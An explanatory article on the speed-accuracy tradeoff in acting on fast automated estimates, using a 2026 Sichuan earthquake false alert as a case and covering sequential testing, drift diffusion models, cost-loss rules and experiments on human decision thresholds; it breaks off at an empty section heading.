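# Speed and accuracy in decisions made on fast automated estimates

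## What does a decision-maker give up by acting early on an automated estimate?

Many organisations now get an automated answer to a question within seconds or minutes, and a second answer from trained people after hours or weeks, usually based on more evidence. Emergency services, hospitals, public offices and military staffs have to choose whether to act on the first answer or wait for the second. Deciding sooner makes errors more frequent, a relation called the *speed-accuracy tradeoff*. Earthquake warning allows only a few seconds for the choice, and a second-by-second record of one case from August 2026 shows how the first answer changed.

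At 8:26 a.m. on 24 August 2026, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck Changning county in Yibin, Sichuan province, China. After five seconds, the Institute of Care-life, a private laboratory in Chengdu with its own warning network, estimated the magnitude at 7.7 and sent that figure to phones and smartwatches. The network's estimate then fell to 6.4 at the sixth second and 3.7 at the seventh, according to Reuters' *Chinese research institute apologises after sparking alarm with 7.7 quake alert* (2026). It rose to 4.1 at the eighth second, stood at 3.9 by the sixteenth, and stopped changing at the seventeenth.

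Magnitude is logarithmic, and each unit multiplies an earthquake's energy by about 10^1.5, or 32. The three units between 4.7 and 7.7 therefore multiply it by 10^4.5, or about 32,000, the factor given in Lianhe Zaobao's *四川4.7级地震预警误报7.7级 中国地震局指机构违规播发* (2026). People in Sichuan who looked at their phones that morning saw a number close to the 8.0 of the 2008 earthquake, which killed tens of thousands in the province.

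Twelve seconds later, most of this error was gone, but the final estimate of 3.9 was still 0.8 below the official magnitude, a factor of about 16 in energy. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre, where a seismologist reviewed the event, lists it at 4.9 (EMSC (2026)), a full unit above the final estimate.

If a system averages n independent readings, its expected squared error is b² + σ²/n, where σ is the random scatter of a single reading and b is a systematic error that all the readings share. Waiting longer increases n, which shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change b². One earthquake cannot show that the 3.9 came from a systematic error, since the shortfall may have been peculiar to that event. But the institute said it would improve its magnitude calculation for shallow earthquakes, which hints at a fault in the method. Its director, Wang Tun, attributed the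 deviation to randomness in an interview in Shangyou News' *成都高新减灾所所长：该反省的反省，但不会放弃预警* (2026). He added that sensor sites, signals and algorithms differ between networks, but named no specific cause.

An earlier Sichuan earthquake shows more clearly which errors waiting can correct. In 2013 the national automatic system put the Lushan earthquake at 5.9, and analysts later revised it by hand to 7.0. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *2013年四川芦山MS7.0地震自动速报震级偏差分析及方法改进*, replayed the records of 40 stations within 320 km of the epicentre and found two causes. Some of the records were clipped because the shaking had exceeded the range of the instrument, so the peaks were missing and waiting would not have restored them. The system had also released its figure while the calculated magnitude was still climbing steeply, because the later and stronger waves had not fully arrived at some of the stations.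 Waiting would have corrected this second error. A decision-maker who acts early therefore gives up whatever correction later evidence would have brought, which can be large, but waiting does not correct faults in the method.

### The estimate and the decision

The 7.7 was a *fast estimate*, a figure or classification that a machine produces automatically before any expert has examined the case. The European centre's 4.9 came from *expert analysis*, the slower examination of the same case by trained people with more evidence or more time. Sending the 7.7 to the public was a decision, which the people who ran the network had made in advance when they chose the second at which an alert would go out, who would receive it, and whose name it would carry.

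Most of the official complaint concerned the decision to send the alert. Xinhua's *中国地震局回应成都高新减灾研究所误报7.7级地震预警* (2026) reports that the China Earthquake Administration accused the institute of sending it nationwide without authorisation and under the name of the official warning network. The institute disputes that it misused the name. The Sichuan authorities had ended their agreement with the institute on 22 July. A journalist in Guangzhou, roughly 1,000 km from the epicentre, received the alert. It may have reached so far partly because of the estimate, since a real 7.7 would shake a much larger area than a 4.7. But the institute could have acted differently on the same estimate at the fifth second.

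The institute could have waited. A *stopping rule* says when to stop gathering evidence and act, and the institute's rule that morning amounted to releasing the first figure it had. If the rule had been to wait for two successive estimates within half a unit of each other, the alert would have gone out at the eighth second with a magnitude of 4.1. Such a rule is easy to invent once the sequence is known, and nobody should trust one based on a single earthquake. The formal theory derives stopping rules from error rates and the losses from errors and delay.

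The *cost of delay*, the loss that each unit of time without action brings, matters most here. Warning is possible because electronic signals travel faster than seismic waves, and the margin depends on distance. Global Times' *Early warning system alerts over 129,000 before 4.7 earthquake* (2024) reported that in September 2024 the institute's network gave the city of Hefei three seconds' notice of another magnitude 4.7 earthquake and the city of Chuzhou eleven. Waiting another twelve seconds, the time the Yibin estimate took to settle, would have used up both warnings. According to Xinmei Shen, Chengdu once had 61 seconds' notice of a magnitude 6.0 earthquake 261 km away, and the same wait would have used up about a fifth of that warning. The right moment to act on the same estimate can therefore differ from town to town.

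A *false alarm* is acting when there was nothing to act on, and a *miss* is failing to act when there was. The Yibin alert was a false alarm for the journalist in Guangzhou, but people near the epicentre felt distinct shaking, and it was reasonable for them to get under a table. If the first estimate had instead been 4.7 for a real 7.7, no alert would have sounded in distant towns, and the result would have been a miss.

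The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond. Getting under a table or slowing a train is a *provisional action*, which people can take on the fast estimate and withdraw when the expert analysis arrives, whereas they can't take back a jump from a window. Recipients also differ in how readily they believe an automated alert. China Daily's *False quake warning sent to cellphones* (2015) reports that when the same institute sent out a false alert in August 2015, a man ran out of a Chengdu railway station and a few other passengers followed him. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough *automation bias*. The man may not have shown it, because his phone had given him 35 seconds, and it was defensible to run first and ring a friend near the supposed epicentre afterwards. The term fits better when people had time to check and did not.

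### Why the base rate matters

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases are real, so the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are real, is 1 percent. Suppose also that an automated test is right 90 percent of the time, both on the real cases and on the others. It flags 90 of the 100 real cases and 990 of the 9,900 others, or 1,080 cases in total. Its *predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that are real, is therefore 90/1,080, or about 8 percent. A decision-maker who acts on every flagged case will be wrong eleven times out of twelve, even though the test is 90 percent accurate.

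The predictive value is low because real cases are rare, not because the test is faulty. With a base rate of p, a detection rate of s and a false alarm rate of f among the cases that are not real, the predictive value is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). When p is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. The same test would have a predictive value of 50 percent at a base rate of 10 percent, and of 90 percent if half the cases were real. At the original base rate, catching all 100 real cases would raise the predictive value only to 9 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 48 percent, because only 99 false alarms would remain beside the 90 correct ones.

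Experts can do some of that cutting. In a *series arrangement*, the machine screens the cases first and the expert sees only those it flags. Here the expert would examine 1,080 cases instead of 10,000 and could throw out most of the 990 false alarms, but would never see the 10 real cases that the machine cleared. In a *parallel arrangement*, the machine and the expert work on the same cases at the same time, and someone then combines their answers. The expert would have a chance of catching those 10 cases, but would have roughly nine times as much work.

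The base rate for earthquakes follows the Gutenberg–Richter law, log₁₀ N = a − bM, where N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more, and a and b are constants for the region (Qin 2000, *地震震级误差对b值的影响*). Because b is usually near 1, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each whole step up in magnitude. The official catalogue held 257 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more within 200 km of the Yibin epicentre over the previous five years, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *四川宜宾长宁4.7级地震 网民收7.7级预警官方致歉*. If b is 1, this implies about five earthquakes of magnitude 4.7 or more in five years, and one of 7.7 or more in roughly a thousand years. The second figure is a long extrapolation from five years of mostly small events, and the local faults may not follow the law up to that magnitude. Even so, before any sensor had picked it up, an earthquake near Yibin was far more likely to be a 4.7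 than a 7.7.

Qin assumes that recorded magnitudes are normally distributed around the true ones. If a raw early estimate is too, with a standard deviation of σ, and nobody has yet corrected it for the base rate, the best guess at the true magnitude is the raw estimate minus b × ln 10 × σ². With b at 1 and σ at half a unit, the correction is about 0.6. With σ at a whole unit, it is 2.3, and a raw 7.7 becomes a best guess of 5.4. Whether a 7.7 at the fifth second means a catastrophe or probably a moderate earthquake therefore depends heavily on σ at that moment.

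Only *validation* can supply that number, by measuring an estimate's errors against a trusted answer on cases like those people will use it for. UDN's *四川7.7級地震？！陸地震局：研究所冒用官方名義* (2026) reported that the institute described the 7.7 as its largest deviation in fifteen years of service. The largest error doesn't show how large the errors usually are. Testing the system on the 257 nearby earthquakes would be a start, but by the Gutenberg–Richter law nearly all of them were small, and a system's record on small earthquakes may be a poor guide to how it performs on a large one.

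### From reaction times to a curve of accuracy against time

*The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) recounts how scientists timed decisions long before they took much interest in how errors vary with speed. In the mid-1800s Hermann von Helmholtz measured how fast a signal travels along a frog's nerve, and others soon adapted his logic to time the stages of thought. Studies of movement first showed the relation between speed and errors in 1899. In 1911 Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer, sorted their answers by response time, and found that accuracy varied with time in an orderly way. Statisticians supplied an explanation in the 1940s, when Abraham Wald and, independently, Alan Turing worked out how to sample evidence piece by piece and stop once it is strong enough. Stone turned this into a model of human choice in 1960, in which evidence accumulates noisily until it reaches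 a threshold, and a lower threshold gives faster answers but more mistakes. In 1972 Swensson tested the rival idea that hurried people mix blind guesses with complete decisions. After he set aside the trials that looked like guesses, accuracy on the harder judgements still varied with response time, so an early answer can rest on partial evidence and still be useful.

Later experimenters set deadlines instead of letting their subjects choose when to respond, and plotted accuracy at each deadline. Heitz and Engle, for example, used deadlines between 200 and 700 milliseconds in a task where people had to name a letter among distracting neighbours. They fitted an exponential approach to a limit, A(t) = A_max × (1 − e^(−r(t − t₀))), where A is accuracy above chance. Until t₀, people are only guessing. After that, accuracy climbs at a rate r towards a ceiling, A_max. Each equal wait closes the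 same fraction of the remaining gap, so accuracy rises most just after t₀. Researchers need to measure the three quantities separately. Heitz and Engle wanted to know whether people with a smaller working memory take in evidence more slowly or would do worse however long they had, and they could not have distinguished the two from accuracy at a single deadline.

Heitz's review finds the tradeoff between speed and accuracy in ants, bumblebees, monkeys and people, but each tradeoff curve describes one method applied to one kind of problem. A different method has its own curve and can be more accurate at every moment. At Yibin, the official network sent its alert to more than 10 million users around the epicentre six seconds after the earthquake, and its first estimate was magnitude 5.4. That was 0.7 too high by the official magnitude, while the institute's estimate was still 0.8 too low at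 the seventeenth second. Against the European figure of 4.9, the official network's error was 0.5 and the institute's was 1.0. The official method was faster and no worse in this case, but one earthquake is weak evidence about the two networks in general. In October 2021 the Sichuan authorities themselves reported a magnitude 8.1 earthquake that had not happened, as Asia Business Daily's *China Sichuan Province Earthquake Bureau 8.1 Earthquake... False Report* relates. Yibin still shows that a later answer isn't necessarily more accurate. A machine and a team of experts are also two different methods, so someone has to measure whether the experts' later answer is better, and by how much.

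## When is it rational to stop gathering evidence and act?

After each new piece of evidence, a decision-maker can act or wait for more. The best moment to stop depends on how often the evidence is wrong, how much harm an error would do and how much harm a further wait would do. Anyone who knows these quantities can calculate when to stop. Abraham Wald worked out the basic method in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing.

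### Adding up evidence until it reaches a threshold

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) sets out the *sequential probability ratio test*, a method for deciding between two hypotheses, such as that a building is on fire or that it is not. After each reading, the decision-maker calculates how probable that reading would be under each hypothesis, divides the first probability by the second to get the *likelihood ratio*, and adds the ratio's logarithm to a running total. The decision-maker keeps taking readings until the total rises above an upper threshold and they accept the first hypothesis, or it falls below a lower threshold and they accept the second.

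The thresholds depend on the error rates the decision-maker will tolerate. For a false alarm rate of α and a miss rate of β, they are about log((1 − β)/α) and log(β/(1 − α)). If both rates are 5 percent, the thresholds are about 2.94 and −2.94 in natural logarithms.

Suppose each reading is either yes or no and is right with probability 0.7. A yes is then 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely when the true answer is yes as when it is no. Each yes adds log(7/3), or 0.85, to the total, and each no subtracts the same amount. A yes and a no cancel out, so only the lead of one answer over the other matters. A lead of three brings the total to 2.54, still below the threshold, and a lead of four brings it to 3.39, above the threshold.

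If both answers were equally likely at the start, a lead of k readings makes the leading answer (7/3)^k times as probable as the other, so the error rate on stopping is 1/(1 + (7/3)^k). Each reading moves the lead towards the true answer by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. At the end, the lead is k in the right direction or k in the wrong one, so the average lead towards the true answer is k(1 − 2 × error rate). Dividing this by 0.4 gives the mean number of readings.

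The table shows what happens when an error costs 100 and a reading costs either 1 or 4.

| Lead required | Error rate | Mean number of readings | Total cost, reading costs 1 | Total cost, reading costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 1.0 | 31.0 | 34.0 |
| 2 | 15.5% | 3.4 | 19.0 | **29.3** |
| 3 | 7.3% | 6.4 | 13.7 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 | **12.6** | 40.7 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 12.1 | 13.6 | 50.0 |

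When the loss per reading is small, the best rule is to wait for a lead of four. When it is four times as large, it is better to stop at a lead of two, even though the decision will be wrong almost five times as often. At that higher loss per reading, waiting for a lead of five loses 50 on average, the same as tossing a coin at the start. When the loss per reading is small, setting the threshold one step too high or too low increases the average total loss by less than a tenth, so a rough idea of the losses is often good enough.

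A simpler rule would fix the number of readings in advance and go with the majority. Matching the 3.3 percent error rate would then take 19 readings, about twice the mean of 9.3 for the rule with a lead of four. Wald had conjectured that no test with error rates as low as his test's needs fewer readings on average, and Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved it in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. But in roughly 7 percent of cases, the rule with a lead of four needs more than 19 readings, because the early ones happen to contradict one another.

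The base rate sets the starting point of the total. If only 1 percent of cases are real, the total starts at log(1/99), or −4.6, and a yes needs a lead of ten instead of four to be equally trustworthy. With the costs in the table, even one reading is not worth taking, because dismissing every case loses 1 percent of 100, or 1 on average, and the first reading alone would cost that much. Looking for rare events is worthwhile only when a miss costs much more than 100.

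### Evidence that arrives continuously

If the readings become smaller and more frequent, the running total turns into a continuous path, and the test becomes the *drift diffusion model*. Psychologists use it to describe quick human choices, but it also describes the best possible procedure for evidence of this kind. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006), give it as

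dx = A dt + c dW.

Here x is the balance of evidence at time t, and the drift A is the average rate at which evidence for the correct answer builds up. The last term adds random noise of size c. The decision falls when x reaches z or −z. The error rate and the mean decision time are then

error rate = 1/(1 + e^(2Az/c²)),

mean decision time = (z/A) × tanh(Az/c²).

The second formula has the same form as the one for the number of readings, because tanh(Az/c²) equals 1 minus twice the error rate. When A and c are both 1, a threshold of 1 gives an error rate of 12 percent and a mean time of 0.76. Doubling the threshold cuts the error rate to 1.8 percent but raises the mean time to 1.93.

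Bogacz and colleagues show that the best threshold is highest for problems of intermediate difficulty. When the drift is zero, the evidence carries no information and waiting only adds delay, so the best threshold is zero and one should decide at once. The threshold rises as the evidence becomes informative, then falls again once the evidence is so clear that hardly any noise needs averaging out.

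In a single emergency, delay costs whatever the fire or the flood destroys in the meantime. For someone who works through a queue of cases, such as a reader of medical scans, delay also postpones the next case. A natural aim is then to maximise the *reward rate*, the number of correct decisions per unit of time. In its simplest form this is

reward rate = (1 − error rate)/(mean decision time + D),

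where D is the time that passes between one decision and the start of the next, including the time it takes to respond. Bogacz and colleagues prove that exactly one threshold maximises it.

If A and c are 1 and D is 2, the best threshold is about 0.65, which gives an error rate of 21 percent and 0.33 correct decisions per unit of time. Guessing immediately would give 0.25. A threshold of 2 would also give 0.25, because 98 percent of decisions would be correct but each would take much longer. If D rises to 10, the best threshold rises to about 1.45 and the error rate falls to 5 percent, because deciding faster gains little when most of the time passes between cases.

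The reward rate counts an error only as a missed reward, but some errors, such as missing a tumour, do more harm than that. Bogacz and colleagues therefore also examine measures with an explicit penalty for errors. Each measure has a single best threshold, which rises with the penalty. Experiments can show whether people come close to these thresholds.

### Why the threshold should fall over time

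A constant threshold is best if an inconclusive reading leaves the decision-maker in the same position as before. Under a deadline, each reading leaves fewer for later. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, point out that the best threshold then falls over time, even if the penalty for each unit of time is constant.

In the worked example, where each reading carries a penalty of 1 and an error carries a penalty of 100, one can calculate the best rule by working backwards from the deadline. The rule is to stop when one answer leads by four if eight or more readings remain, by three if three to seven remain, by two if two remain, and by one if only one remains. When one answer leads by one and one reading remains, that reading can at most produce a tie, which gives no reason to prefer the other answer, so it isn't worth taking. With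 a lead of three and seven readings left, a reversal is possible but too unlikely to justify continuing.

The threshold should also fall when the decision-maker doesn't know in advance how hard the case is. Suppose that half of all cases yield readings that are right 70 percent of the time, and the other half yield readings no better than coin tosses. After 20 readings split equally between the two sides, the odds that the readings are no better than coin tosses have risen from even to nearly six to one. After 40 split the same way, they are 33 to one. A decision-maker who knew that the readings were 70 percent reliable would attribute the tie to chance and continue as if starting over, but one who is unsure should increasingly suspect that further readings won't help.

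*Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) derives the best stopping rule for someone choosing between two options of unknown value. The person starts with a normally distributed belief about each value and receives noisy signals, and each unit of time spent deciding reduces the payoff by a fixed amount. The best rule is to stop once the estimated difference in value exceeds a threshold that falls steadily to zero. The corresponding threshold for the raw total of the signals also goes to zero, roughly as 1/(g + ht), where g and h are constants that grow with the reduction in payoff per unit of time. This second threshold can rise for a while before it falls, because the same total means less when it comes from a longer series of signals.

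The threshold declines in this model for two reasons. New evidence changes a well-informed belief less than a vague one, and evidence that stays balanced for a long time suggests that the two options are about equally good, so choosing the worse one would do little harm. The second reason often doesn't apply to warnings or diagnoses. A scan may be hard to read even though the patient has a dangerous tumour, and missing the tumour is no less harmful because the scan has stayed unclear for a long time. Fudenberg and colleagues mention an earlier result by the statistician John Bather for a case like this, where the stakes are known and only the strength of the signal is uncertain. The threshold still goes to zero, but more slowly, as 1/√t. A decision-maker facing an unclear scan should therefore give up on that source of evidence eventually, but later than someone choosing between two options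 that may be equally good.

All this assumes that the cost of time stays constant. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if the cost can vary over time in any way, practically every threshold, rising or falling, is the best one for some pattern of costs. To defend a stopping rule as rational, an organisation therefore has to state its cost of delay separately. Otherwise it could justify almost any rule after the fact by assuming costs that make it right.

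### Why slow decisions can be less accurate

When an experimenter imposes the deadline, as Heitz and Engle did in their letter task, later answers are more accurate because they rest on more evidence. This is compatible with the fact that slow decisions are often the worse ones when the decision-maker chooses when to answer.

Under the rule with a lead of four, some cases reach that lead after four readings and others after 40, but the error rate is 3.3 percent in both groups because the evidence on stopping is equally strong. The extra readings in the slow cases cancelled each other out. Fudenberg and colleagues prove more generally that, when a single problem is repeated many times, accuracy is the same at every decision time if the threshold is constant and declines with decision time if the threshold falls.

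A mixture of easy and hard cases adds to the effect. Suppose that readings are right 90 percent of the time in half the cases and 60 percent in the other half, and that the rule is to stop when one answer leads by two readings. Decisions made at the second reading are correct 87 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent at the fourth and 75 percent at the sixth. Accuracy falls, even though the readings in each case remain equally reliable, because easy cases tend to be decided early. Later decisions therefore include a larger share of hard cases, on which this rule is right only 69 percent of the time.

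Forcing every decision at the first reading would lower overall accuracy from 84 percent to 75 percent, so such a record does not show that the slow decisions should have been quicker. An organisation that compares its fast and slow decisions has the same problem, because the slower cases were probably harder from the start. To learn how waiting affects accuracy, it has to compare the early and late answers on the same cases.

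Fudenberg and colleagues show that for an optimal decision-maker, these selection effects at least offset the benefit of the extra evidence, averaged over many problems. The result requires the decision-maker to start with correct beliefs about the mix of problems. It doesn't apply to someone who expects easy cases and gets hard ones, because they have set the threshold for the wrong mix.

### When a probability is high enough to act on

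The worked example gave both kinds of error the same cost. For most warnings, a miss costs far more than a false alarm. Let C be the cost of acting, which one pays whether or not the danger is real, and L the loss that acting would avoid if it is. Not acting then costs pL on average, where p is the probability that the danger is real. Acting is cheaper when

p > C/L.

Meteorologists call this the *cost-loss rule*. Getting under a table takes so little effort that a probability of one in a thousand may justify it. Evacuating a hospital endangers patients, so it needs a much higher probability. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1 percent, only 8 percent of the flagged cases were real, but acting on each of them is still right if the cost of acting is less than 8 percent of the loss it would avoid. That cost should also include the damage a false alarm does to later warnings, since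 people who have run outside for nothing may stay put the next time. This damage is hard to estimate, but leaving it out makes C/L too low.

The rule compares acting now with never acting. Often there is a third choice, which is to wait for the expert analysis and then decide. Suppose that acting costs 20 and would avoid a loss of 100, and that the probability of a real danger is 30 percent. The cost-loss rule says to act, because 0.3 is more than 20/100. But if the expert analysis will settle the matter, someone who waits pays the 20 only in the 30 percent of cases that turn out to be real, which comes to 6 on average. Against this stands the loss D that the danger, if real, inflicts during the wait. Waiting is better when

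p(C + D) < C,

which in this example means when D is below about 47. If almost half of the possible damage would happen before the experts finish, one should act at once. If the damage comes slowly, one should wait, although the probability is already above the threshold.

The advantage of waiting depends on the action being irreversible. If one can withdraw the action and recover 15 of the 20 when the alarm proves false, acting immediately costs only 9.5 on average, and waiting is better only when D is below about 12. If one can recover everything, acting immediately is never worse than waiting. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its *option value*. An irreversible action eliminates this value, so the probability must be high enough to make up for that loss as well as for C.

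An expert analysis that is often wrong resolves less uncertainty, so it is worth less of a delay. Failing to act can be as irreversible as acting. For example, it is too late to slow the trains once strong shaking has reached a town. An earthquake warning may leave only a few seconds, which is too short for any expert analysis, so the simple cost-loss rule is close to the right one. When the decision is whether to demolish a damaged building, waiting a few days usually does little harm and has a large option value.

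### Programs that can stop at any moment

The choice between a quick answer and a better one also arises when a computer is working on data it already has. In the late 1980s the computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy coined the term *anytime algorithm* for a program that returns a usable answer whenever someone interrupts it, and generally a better one the longer it has run. For example, a route planner might start with any passable route and keep looking for shorter ones. At about the same time, Eric Horvitz studied when a program should stop computing because further improvement no longer justifies the delay. Shlomo Zilberstein later developed methods for combining anytime algorithms and deciding during a run how long to let them continue.

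These methods rely on a *performance profile*, which gives the expected quality of the answer for each running time. Suppose the profile rises rapidly and then levels off, like the accuracy curves from the letter task, and the answer's value after t seconds is 100 × (1 − e^(−0.5t)). The program should stop when running longer would add less value than the delay takes away. If each second of delay takes away 5, that happens after 4.6 seconds. If it takes away 20, that happens after 1.8 seconds, and if it takes away 50 or more, the program isn't worth running at all.

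Some programs produce nothing until they finish, but can work to a time budget that the user sets in advance. The user can make such a program interruptible by running it with a budget of one second, then two, then four, and so on, and keeping the latest answer. At worst, the interruption comes just before a run ends, and the latest answer is from a run that took about a quarter of the total time. If the user had known the deadline, a single run could have used all of that time.

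The warning network at Yibin also had an answer ready every second, but to calculate a stopping time, the operators would also need a performance profile. Here, that means the typical size of the error at the fifth second, the sixth and so on, over many earthquakes.

### When the error rate is unknown

Every calculation above assumes that the reliability of the evidence is known. Suppose the readings in the worked example are right 60 percent of the time rather than 70, but nobody knows this. The decision-maker still waits for a lead of four and believes the error rate is 3.3 percent, when it is actually 16.5 percent, five times as high. The mean number of readings rises from 9.3 to 13.4, and the total cost rises from 12.6 to 29.9.

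In this case the stopping rule is still right, since a lead of four is also the best choice at 60 percent reliability. But the decision-maker will be too confident in the answer, and that error will affect every later step that uses that confidence. An action that costs 90 percent of the loss it would avoid is worthwhile at a probability of 96.7 percent and wasteful at 83.5 percent. In the extreme case, where the source's readings are pure coin tosses, one answer will still get four ahead eventually, after 16 readings on average, and the formula will still put the probability of error at 3.3 percent.

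The test also assumes that the readings err independently, since only then can their logarithms be added. If four sensors share a fault and always agree, a lead of four is no more reliable than a single reading, and the error rate is 30 percent. Successive estimates from the same earthquake network are not independent either, because each reuses most of the data from the one before. A rule that waits for two successive estimates to agree, like the one suggested earlier for Yibin, would partly be checking the data against themselves.

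Some errors remain however long one waits. Bogacz and colleagues consider a drift that varies from case to case, with mean m and standard deviation s. In some cases the drift is negative, so the evidence as a whole points to the wrong answer. Whatever the threshold, the error rate cannot fall below the share of such cases, which is Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m is twice s, the minimum error rate is 2.3 percent, and if they are equal, it is 16 percent. When the drift is negative, raising the threshold only makes the decision-maker slower and more certain of a wrong answer. These errors correspond, in yes-or-no decisions, to the systematic error that averaging more readings cannot remove.

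A wrong base rate does similar damage even if the decision-maker knows exactly how reliable each reading is. If the decision-maker starts from even odds when only 1 percent of cases are real, a lead of four readings for yes seems to make the danger 97 percent probable. The true probability is 23 percent.

Someone who does not know a source's exact reliability can still choose a threshold that is safe across a plausible range. Keeping the error rate below 5 percent at any reliability from 60 to 70 percent requires waiting until one answer leads by eight readings. If the true reliability is 70 percent, that takes 20 readings on average, compared with 9.3 for someone who knew the figure and could stop at a lead of four. Not knowing the reliability therefore more than doubles the average wait, even when the source is at the top of the range. Establishing the range requires checking the source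 against answers that did not depend on it. Further readings from the same source cannot reveal a fault they all share, because they will agree with one another whether they are right or wrong.

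## How well do people balance speed against accuracy?

In laboratory tasks that pay for correct answers, most people wait somewhat longer than they should. Researchers estimate a person's threshold by fitting the drift diffusion model to their errors and response times, and usually compare it with the threshold that maximises the reward rate.

In *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010) ran two such experiments at Princeton. In the first, 20 people watched a field of dots and pressed a key to indicate whether the motion was to the left or right. Only 11 percent of the dots moved together from frame to frame, and the rest jumped at random. In the second, 60 people judged whether asterisks filled more or less than half of a ten-by-ten grid. Easy grids held 40 or 60 asterisks, and difficult ones held 47 or 53. Each correct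 answer earned one cent, and the highest earner in each group of 20 won $100. The blocks lasted a fixed four or seven minutes, so people who answered slowly saw fewer problems.

The researchers set the delay between an answer and the next problem at half a second, one second or two seconds. In a fourth condition, the delay was half a second after a correct answer and two seconds after a wrong one. Someone who maximises the reward rate should set a higher threshold when the delay is longer. They should also treat the fourth condition like a constant delay of two seconds, because only the sum of the ordinary delay and the extra delay after a wrong answer affects the best threshold. They should never spend more than about a fifth of the interval between decisions weighing the evidence, which is at most two seconds if the interval is ten seconds, and less on problems that are very easy or nearly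 hopeless.

The participants raised their thresholds when the delay was longer, and made fewer errors as a result. But their response times differed between the two conditions they should have treated alike, and their thresholds were too high on average. In the asterisk task, the excess was statistically significant in seven of the eight combinations of delay and difficulty.

The highest earners came much closer to maximising their reward rate. Among people with above-median earnings in the asterisk task, thresholds did not differ significantly from the best ones in seven of the eight combinations. The top 30 percent of earners across both experiments also matched the predicted relation between errors and decision time almost everywhere. Bogacz and colleagues conclude that a substantial minority of people maximise the reward rate.

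This is less surprising than it sounds because people were sorted by earnings, and a threshold close to the best one helps someone earn more. If thresholds vary widely, a few people will be near the best one by luck, and any remaining difference is harder to detect in a smaller group. But luck does not explain why high earners took longer when the delay was longer, a difference that appeared and settled within about the first 20 problems of a block. The often quoted share of 30 to 50 percent comes from where the researchers divided the ranking, so it does not measure how many people get the balance right.

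Simen, Contreras and colleagues (2009), in *Reward rate optimization in two-alternative decision making*, tested only nine people but collected many more decisions from each. Three of these researchers also worked on the experiments with 80 participants, so the two studies are not fully independent. *Learning to maximize reward rate* (2014) describes one task, in which participants judged moving dots in four-minute blocks with different delays. Thresholds again rose with the delay and were again too high on average. According to *Optimal or not; depends on the task* (2018), participants were close to the optimum at long delays but still too cautious. The same habit of caution loses less money at long delays than at short ones because the best threshold is higher.

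The best results come from a task that combines sight and motion. *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making* (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed an experiment in which people travelled slightly to the left or right of straight ahead and reported the direction as quickly and accurately as they could. They saw a flowing pattern, felt their own movement, or had both cues, and the clarity of the pattern varied at random. The paper's rank tests imply ten participants. For each participant, the researchers calculated the highest reward rate that a model with the same abilities could reach. The median participant reached 93.7 percent of that rate, and all but one exceeded 90 percent.

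Guessing at once would have lowered the reward rate by only 25 to 30 percent, so the median participant had closed roughly three quarters of the gap between guessing and the optimum. The result also depends on Drugowitsch and colleagues' assumption that each correct answer was worth one unit to participants, who weren't paid for correct answers or told during the main experiment whether they were right. The median fell to about 88 percent when the researchers used a stricter standard, a model without the participants' habitual preference for one of the two answers. Not all the deviations were towards caution. For the participant whose results the paper plots in detail, the best thresholds would generally have made answers slower and more accurate on trials with only the visual cue.

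### Why people wait too long

People may simply dislike being wrong. To test this, Bogacz and colleagues added a penalty q for each error to the reward rate:

modified reward rate = (1 − error rate − q × error rate)/(mean decision time + D).

They then fitted q to each group. The best fit was 0.14 for the top 30 percent of earners, 0.49 for the middle 60 percent and 0.98 for the bottom 10 percent. The middle group behaved as if each mistake cost them about half a cent on top of the cent they failed to earn. For this group, the data were more than 10^20 times as likely under the formula with the penalty as under the plain reward rate. This is strong evidence that these people were not maximising the reward rate, but weaker evidence about their reasons, because any motive for waiting longer would increase q.

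People respond to real penalties. *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* (2021) found that larger penalties raised people's thresholds and larger rewards lowered them, as would be expected of someone maximising their reward rate. A person who felt each error as a small loss would presumably raise their threshold too.

Another explanation is that people allow for their own errors in judging time. The best threshold depends on the delay between problems, which participants have to estimate, and setting the threshold too high lowers the rate of correct decisions less than setting it too low. In the earlier example with a delay of 2, the best threshold of 0.65 gave 0.33 correct decisions per unit of time. Doubling the threshold lowers this rate to 0.30, while reducing the threshold to zero lowers the rate to 0.25. Someone who is unsure of the delay, or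 whose threshold varies from one problem to the next, should therefore aim a little high.

Miriam Zacksenhouse, with Bogacz and Holmes, calculated what people should do if they want the best guaranteed result despite misjudging the delay. Their curve fitted the Princeton data slightly better than the best curve based on valuing accuracy. This is weak evidence, because both curves have a free parameter and bend the same way. The two explanations differ more clearly in their predictions about individuals. If misjudged time is the cause, people with a poor sense of time should be the most cautious, and a visible clock should help them, whereas it should make little difference if the cause is a dislike of errors.

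Inexperience probably contributes as well. According to the review in *Of monkeys and men* (2015), some participants favoured accuracy over reward rate, at least while the task was new to them. The Princeton experiments included only 35 to 40 minutes of paid work, so many participants may still have been at that stage. Drugowitsch and colleagues also found signs of unfinished learning. Their participants' thresholds were closest to the best ones where a wrong setting would have lost the most and furthest away where it would have lost little, as one would expect if people improve by trial and error and stop early.

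Waiting may even help beginners in the long run. Rats in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* answered too slowly to maximise their reward early in training, but came close to the maximum by the end. The paper's mathematical analysis suggests that waiting helps because quick answers leave little time to look at the stimulus, which slows learning. If people learn in the same way, some of what looks like excess caution in a single session would have improved their performance in later sessions, had there been any.

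### Dividing time between choices

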